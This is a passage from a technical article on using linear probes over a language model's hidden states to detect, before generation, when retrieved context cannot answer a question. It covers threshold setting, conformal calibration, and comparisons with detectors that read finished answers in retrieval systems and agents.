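The researcher would keep the direction fixed and compute its AUROC for missing answers on the reversed prompts alone. A value well above 0.5 would mean that the score tracks whether the passage lacks the answer, and a value well below 0.5 would mean that it tracks whether the model is about to abstain. The new prompt may shift all the scores, but a uniform shift would not change the AUROC. The test should include only questions on which the model obeys the reversed instruction, and small models may not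 obey it often enough.

A matching steering test would show what adding the direction does. The prompt tells the model to use the passage if it contains the answer and its memory if it doesn't, without offering the option to decline. The passage says that the bridge opened in 1938, so without steering the model should reply "1938". If adding the direction makes the model treat the passage as lacking the answer, it should reply "1932" from memory. If the direction makes the model inclined to abstain, it should decline. Adding a random vector of the same length would show whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect.

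The direction could reflect both whether the passage contains the answer and whether the model is about to decline, since a model that declines because the answer is missing has to derive the second from the first at some layer. Repeating both tests at every layer would show where. If the pattern in Xin and colleagues' features holds, the scores should follow the passage in the earlier layers and the coming reply in the later ones, and a grounding probe should read the layers before the change.

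## Acting on the flag before any text is produced

Once a model has read its prompt, scoring the hidden state takes a single dot product. Rathmayr and colleagues timed this at under half a millisecond for their linear probe. The system can then let the model answer, search for more documents, decline, answer with a warning, or hold the answer back until a checker has compared it with the context.

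The score doesn't indicate why the answer is missing. If a customer asks a help desk about refunds on sale items, the search may have returned the wrong page of the policy, or the policy may not mention sale items at all. A second search can find the right page if there is one, and wastes only a little time if there isn't. It is therefore sensible to search again when a question is flagged, and to abstain only if it is still flagged afterwards.

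### Setting the threshold from the costs of the two errors

A missed flag lets the model invent an answer, and a false alarm withholds or delays a good one. Let A be the cost of refusing an answerable question and B the cost of answering an unanswerable one. A system that can only answer or decline should decline when

p > A / (A + B),

where p is the probability that the context lacks the answer. Suppose the help desk measures costs in units of one search. It counts 5 for turning away a customer whose question the documents answer, and 20 for inventing a refund rule. The threshold is then 5/25 = 0.2, so the model sometimes declines even though the documents probably contain the answer.

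The option of another search adds a second threshold. If a search costs 1 and finds the missing passage half the time, the expected costs are:

| Action | Expected cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 20p | p is below 0.10 |
| Search again, then answer | 1 + 10p | p is between 0.10 and 0.27 |
| Decline now | 5(1 − p) | p is above 0.27 |

The middle row applies to a model that always answers after searching, whatever the search finds. Searching becomes more attractive if the system reads the probe again and declines when the answer is still missing. If that second reading were always correct, searching would have a cost of 1 for every p, and declining immediately would have a lower cost only when p is above 0.8.

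These thresholds apply to a true probability, which a probe's raw output often isn't. A logistic regression trained on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions gives 0.5 when the evidence favours neither class. If only one real question in ten is unanswerable, and each class otherwise resembles its training examples, dividing the output's odds by nine corrects for the difference. An output of 0.5 then means p = 0.1, and the threshold of p = 0.2 corresponds to an output of 0.69. A difference-in-means score isn't a probability, so a team can instead try each threshold on labelled questions from its own traffic and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

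### How many of the flags are right

Suppose 1,000 queries reach the help desk and its documents can't answer 100 of them. The table compares two probes. The weaker probe's rates are close to those of Lavi and colleagues' direction on familiar questions. The stronger probe's rates assume that Seto's reported accuracy of 99.5% holds for both classes.

| | 84% recall, 16% false alarms | 99.5% recall, 0.5% false alarms |
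|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions flagged | 84 | 99.5 |
| Answerable questions flagged | 144 | 4.5 |
| Precision | 37% | 96% |
| Unanswerable questions missed | 16 | 0.5 |

With the weaker probe, nearly two flags in three are wrong, because there are nine answerable questions for every unanswerable one. Whether that matters depends on what a flag triggers. Using the same invented costs, the totals for the 1,000 queries are:

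| Policy | Weaker probe | Stronger probe |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Search again on every query, then answer | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Search again on each flag, then answer | 1,388 | 1,109 |
| Decline on each flag | 1,040 | 33 |
| Search again on each flag, then decline if a perfect second reading still finds no answer | 548 | 114 |

Even at 37% precision, acting on the flags gives a better total than ignoring them. But declining on each flag turns away 144 of the 900 customers whose questions the documents answer, which a company might not accept even with the better total. A warning would be wrong 144 times out of 228, and users would probably learn to ignore it. An unnecessary search does the least harm, provided the extra passages don't make the model's answer worse. The totals also leave out the benefit of finding an answer that the original search missed, so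 they understate the value of searching.

Rathmayr and colleagues' detector, which reads finished answers, shows a similar effect on real data. They tested it on RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people marked the unsupported parts of answers from six models. About 35% of the test answers contain something unsupported, and the largest version of the detector has an F1 of 0.76 at the default threshold. On answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, where the rate is about 10%, they report an F1 of only 0.40. The lower base rate doesn't fully explain the drop, because the detector also ranks those answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.82 compared with 0.89 overall.

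### Conformal thresholds

*Conformal prediction* uses labelled validation data to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose a team wants its probe to miss at most a share α of the unanswerable questions. It collects n unanswerable questions, scores them, and flags every new question that scores at least as high as the k-th lowest of those scores, where

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋.

With 99 validation questions and α = 10%, k is 10. A new unanswerable question is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10% chance of falling below the threshold. The guarantee holds for any probe, but a bad probe will meet it only by flagging nearly every question. It also holds regardless of what share of incoming questions is unanswerable, because the calculation uses only unanswerable questions.

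The argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that the validation questions and the new one could have arrived in any order with equal probability. This assumption fails if the company replaces its search engine or customers start asking about a new product. The 10% is also an average over possible validation sets, so a team with an unlucky set will miss more than 10%.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, applied the idea to pre-generation probes. Their linear probes read Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last prompt token, usually at layer 18 of 32, and predict what the model will do after it has reasoned in text. A probe makes a prediction only when its confidence reaches a threshold q. Otherwise, the model runs as usual. Ashok and May explain the standard conformal guarantee, but in their experiments they use a simpler rule and set q to the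 lowest value at which at least 90% of the confident predictions on the validation data are correct.

For example, suppose a team has 400 validation questions and considers three values of q:

| Confidence threshold q | Verdicts given | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 91 | 91% |
| 0.80 | 180 | 153 | 85% |

The rule picks 0.90, so the probe gives a verdict on a quarter of the questions and defers on the rest. This doesn't guarantee 90% accuracy on new questions. With 91 right out of 100, the true rate could easily be 85%, and choosing the lowest threshold that passes favours thresholds that passed by luck. To be 95% sure that verdicts at a fixed threshold are right more than 90% of the time, a team needs at least 29 of them without an error. In one of Ashok and May's experiments, a probe predicted whether the model would follow a required output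 format, and its confident verdicts were right only 84% of the time on one dataset despite the 90% target.

The probes also predicted whether the model would abstain on two sets of answerable and unanswerable questions with no supplied passage. They gave confident verdicts on about 15% of the questions in one set and 44% in SelfAware, and these verdicts were right more than 90% of the time. A system that relied on them would still have to run the model on most questions. The accuracy figure also means little without the majority baseline. If the model answered nine questions in ten, always predicting that it would answer would be right 90% of the time.

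Deferring doesn't reliably protect against unfamiliar questions either. Ashok and May used confident predictions to skip the model's reasoning on classification tasks, which cut computation by 65% on average and slightly improved accuracy. On datasets the probes hadn't been trained on, it cut computation by 81% but lowered accuracy by 2.3%. The probes deferred less often on those datasets, although their predictions were less reliable.

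### Searching again when the probe raises a flag

Some systems already decide when to search. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, sorts them by what triggers a search: low token probabilities, disagreement between sampled answers, the model's internal states, or the model's own request. It names CtrlA, UAR and SeaKR as methods that use internal states, on the grounds that these reflect a model's confidence more faithfully than its replies do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, describes iterative retrieval, in which the system fetches a few passages, reasons about them and decides whether to search again. A grounding probe could make that decision at the end of each round.

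*Retrieval as Generation* (2026) gives some sign that the necessary information is available at the last prompt token. Its system, GRIP, trains a model to begin its output with one control token if it will answer and another if it will search. When plotted in two dimensions, the hidden states at the end of the prompt form separate clusters for the two decisions. But the model outputs the control token immediately afterwards, so a probe would save almost no time. The training may also have created the separation, as it did for Seto's layer-change score.

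*APEX-Searcher* (2026) makes the decision with a prompt. Its agent breaks a task into subtasks and, for each one, asks the model whether the knowledge gathered so far is enough to answer without searching. The model writes out an analysis before it decides, which takes longer than reading a probe but works with a closed model.

Research papers from 2025 and 2026 don't appear to describe a production system that uses a pre-generation probe to trigger a search. A company could run one without publishing it, but there appear to be no public figures on how often such a probe raises false alarms in real traffic or how much it improves answers.

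### What a later reading can add

A system that acts on an early flag avoids generating a bad answer, but one that waits has more information. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in seven models on 500 TriviaQA questions. The questions came with no context, so the probes predict whether an answer is wrong rather than whether it is ungrounded. They trained probes at the last prompt token and the next four positions, and compared them with each model's output confidence, computed from the probabilities of all the tokens in its finished answer and adjusted for length.

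| Model | Probe before output, AUROC | Best probe at any position, AUROC | Output confidence, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 117M | 0.619 | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.481 | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.631 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 0.658 | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.603 | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.671 | 0.752 |

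Output confidence beats the best probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The gap is 0.101 for Pythia-6.9B and 0.081 for Qwen2.5-7B in the paper's results table, although its introduction gives 0.157 and 0.087. The probe that reads activations before any output is the fairer comparison for an early flag, and the gaps there are 0.158 and 0.122. The best scores and the pre-output scores probably come from different layers, because the paper reports that Pythia-1.4B's signal is strongest before output, yet the model's pre-output score is well below its best score.

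Roy and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers by steering. They took the difference between the average hidden states for wrong and right answers and added it at one layer and the last prompt token, in both directions and at three strengths. This corrected no wrong answers in any of the seven models. Steering along a direction can't supply a fact the model never learned. Zero is still strange, though, because steering on hundreds of wrong answers should make a few of them right by chance. The steering may have been too weak to change the answers or strong enough to ruin them.

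They conclude that such a probe is mainly useful for flagging a question early, and that the flag has to trigger another step, such as abstention or a search. They also argue that methods based on output probabilities can't flag anything before generation. That is true of their confidence measure but not of the first-token probabilities.

An early flag is also more useful for longer answers. A trivia answer is only a few tokens, so waiting for it adds little delay. Waiting takes longer when the model writes a page, and a system that shows each word as the model produces it can't wait for the full answer.

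### Detectors that read the answer

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, built an early detector of this kind. They had Llama 2 13B summarise news articles, reply in conversations using a supplied fact, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. Three annotators marked the unsupported words in each response, and they trained probes to find these words from the hidden states over the response. The best probes detected whether a response contained anything unsupported with F1 scores of 0.75 on news, 0.94 on conversations and 0.90 on restaurants. An expert who judged the same responses scored 0.55, 0.89 and 0.79. Scores for finding the exact words were lower, at 0.55, 0.81 and 0.56.

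Those probes did poorly on tasks they hadn't been trained on, and their scores depended on where the errors came from. On news summaries, probes trained on errors that people had inserted scored 0.66 on the model's own errors, while probes trained on the model's own errors scored only 0.17 on the inserted ones.

Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, measure how far an answer lies from the documents. They average the hidden states of up to eight important answer tokens to get a vector a, convert the retrieved documents into a vector d of the same size, and compute

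D = √((a − d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − d)).

The matrix Σ records how much the differences usually vary in each direction, so a difference counts for more in a direction where they usually vary little. On biomedical questions with Llama 3 8B, the check had an AUROC of 0.942 and added 0.77 milliseconds per answer. GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.948 when judging the same answers but took more than five seconds.

However, the unsupported cases in that test came from replacing the documents with contradictory ones, and CH-Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a detector for artificial errors may do worse on natural ones. In a harder test on multi-step questions, LatentAudit separated supported answers from contradicted ones with an AUROC of about 0.99, but from partly supported ones with only 0.82 to 0.86. Partial support is probably common at a help desk, because searches tend to return passages on the right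 subject.

CORTEX, by Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, gives every token its own score. An open model reads the finished answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once without, and the method subtracts one hidden state from the other:

Δhᵢ = hᵢ(with documents) − hᵢ(without documents).

A token that the documents support should change more, or more consistently, when the documents are present. But a later sentence may draw on the documents only through an earlier one, so a second feature subtracts the change that the earlier answer tokens account for. A small network scores each token from both features, and a final step smooths the scores because unsupported tokens usually come in runs.

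On question-answering examples from RAGTruth, CORTEX's AUROC for single tokens was 0.92 to 0.94, depending on the model that read the answers. Its average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, was only 0.55 to 0.59. Judging by a baseline that ranked tokens no better than chance, about 5% of tokens are unsupported, so even a good ranking produces many false alarms. On HalluRAG, where GPT-4o labelled whole sentences, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.84.

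Rathmayr and colleagues' Grounding Probe also reads answers through a separate model, called the observer. CH-Wang and colleagues had earlier run Llama 2 13B's responses through the 7B and 70B versions and found no significant difference in detection. The Grounding Probe scores the average of the observer's hidden states over the answer. Combining that score with one from a detector that marks unsupported words raised the AUROC on RAGTruth from 0.894 to 0.924.

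When Rathmayr and colleagues read the observer at the last token before the answer, the AUROC was only 0.52. In RAGTruth, the same prompt goes to six models, some of which answer it faithfully while others don't, and the observer has only the prompt, which doesn't identify the model that will answer. The low AUROC therefore doesn't show that pre-generation probes fail, but it does show how much information about an answer's faithfulness can be missing until the answer exists.

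| Method | What it reads | Reported score | Added cost | Access and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavi and colleagues' direction | Prompt only | Macro F1 of 82 to 84 on familiar data | One dot product | Answering model's hidden states; labelled prompts |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Answer tokens | F1 of 0.75 to 0.94 | Small probes on existing hidden states | Hidden states; answers with unsupported words marked |
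| LatentAudit | Important answer tokens and documents | AUROC of 0.905 to 0.948 | 0.77 ms | Answering model's hidden states; 200 labelled answers |
| CORTEX | Answer tokens, with and without documents | AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 per token on RAGTruth | Two passes through a 7B or 8B model | Any answering model; answers with unsupported words marked |
| Grounding Probe | Whole answer, through an observer | AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 | 60 to 198 ms on an A100 GPU | Any answering model; 15,090 labelled answers |

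The scores come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. An operator could use an early probe to trigger a search and a later detector to check the answer. If the operator checks only flagged answers, the detector runs 228 times instead of 1,000 in the help-desk example, but this skips the answers to the 16 unanswerable questions that the probe missed, and any answers in which the model misread a good passage.

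A detector can also run while the model is writing, but its alarm may come too late to prevent the failure. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested probes for a different failure, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. On Mistral, the probes detected 99% of the loops, but usually only after the loop had started. On Apertus and Llama, they warned in time in more than half of cases. Evaluations of grounding detectors should therefore record whether the alarm comes before the unsupported sentence reaches the user.

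### Long answers, reasoning and agents

A pre-generation probe gives one score for the whole reply. That works for a question about a date, but a customer who asks for a summary of the refund policy may get ten claims, nine of them supported, and the score can't show which one is unsupported. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being supported, only about 60% of ten-claim answers will be fully supported. Splitting the request into smaller questions and probing each one would help when the parts are known in advance. Otherwise, a separate check has to look for unsupported claims after the model writes the answer.

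In one of Furumai and colleagues' examples, an answer ends with advice that is sensible but absent from the documents, and CORTEX marks it as unsupported. The documents can fully answer the question even when a model adds such advice, so an accurate answerability probe would raise no flag.

Models that reason before answering create another problem, because the reasoning may change their decision. Ashok and May could sometimes predict the decision from the prompt's hidden state. On eight sets of multiple-choice questions, their probes predicted which answer the model would choose after writing an explanation, which could be as short as two sentences. The probes made confident predictions for an average of 37% of the questions. For the rest, the hidden state either lacked the information or held it in a form the probe couldn't use. A model that writes pages of reasoning has more opportunity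 to find a passage it overlooked or to reason its way to a guess.

Running the probe again at the end of the reasoning, before the visible answer begins, would pick up such changes. However, the system will already have used the compute to generate the reasoning. This second reading also needs its own training examples, because a probe trained at the end of prompts may not work at the end of a chain of reasoning.

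In an agent, every search result or tool output changes the context, so the system has to probe again before each step that could add an unsupported statement. This takes little extra computation, since the model has to process the new material anyway, but the false alarms accumulate. With a false-alarm rate of 16% and independent errors, a run of ten fully grounded steps has an 83% chance of raising at least one false alarm. With a rate of 0.5%, the chance is 5%. An agent that stopped at every flag would therefore rarely finish a long task using the probe with the 16% rate, while an agent that searched again at each flag would only be slower.

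Repeated readings also can't correct a context that already contains something the model made up. *APEX-Searcher* instructs its model to make the best inference it can when knowledge is incomplete and forbids uncertain replies. If the model guesses a date in one subtask and the agent saves it with the retrieved facts, a probe at the next step may correctly indicate that the context answers the question. The agent should therefore keep flagged statements out of the context, or mark them as unverified and not count them as support.

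### New model versions and closed models

A probe is trained on one model's hidden states, and a new version of the model can encode information differently in them. The team then has to collect new hidden states, choose the layer again, retrain the probe and set a new threshold. It can reuse labels for whether the context contains the answer, but it has to redo labels for whether the model's reply was grounded, because the new version may reply differently.

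Even a change in numerical precision can make a probe less accurate. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally loaded their observers at a different precision than in training, and the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. A team that compresses its model to save memory should test the probe again, even if the model's answers look the same.

Customers of a closed model can't read its hidden states, but they can probe a smaller open model on the same prompt and use the resulting flag to trigger a search. However, the open model may fail to use a passage that the closed one would, and its hidden states can't show whether the closed model is about to abstain. The provider could instead compute the score from the closed model's hidden states and return it with each answer. Customers would then have to trust the score or test it on questions whose answerability they already know.
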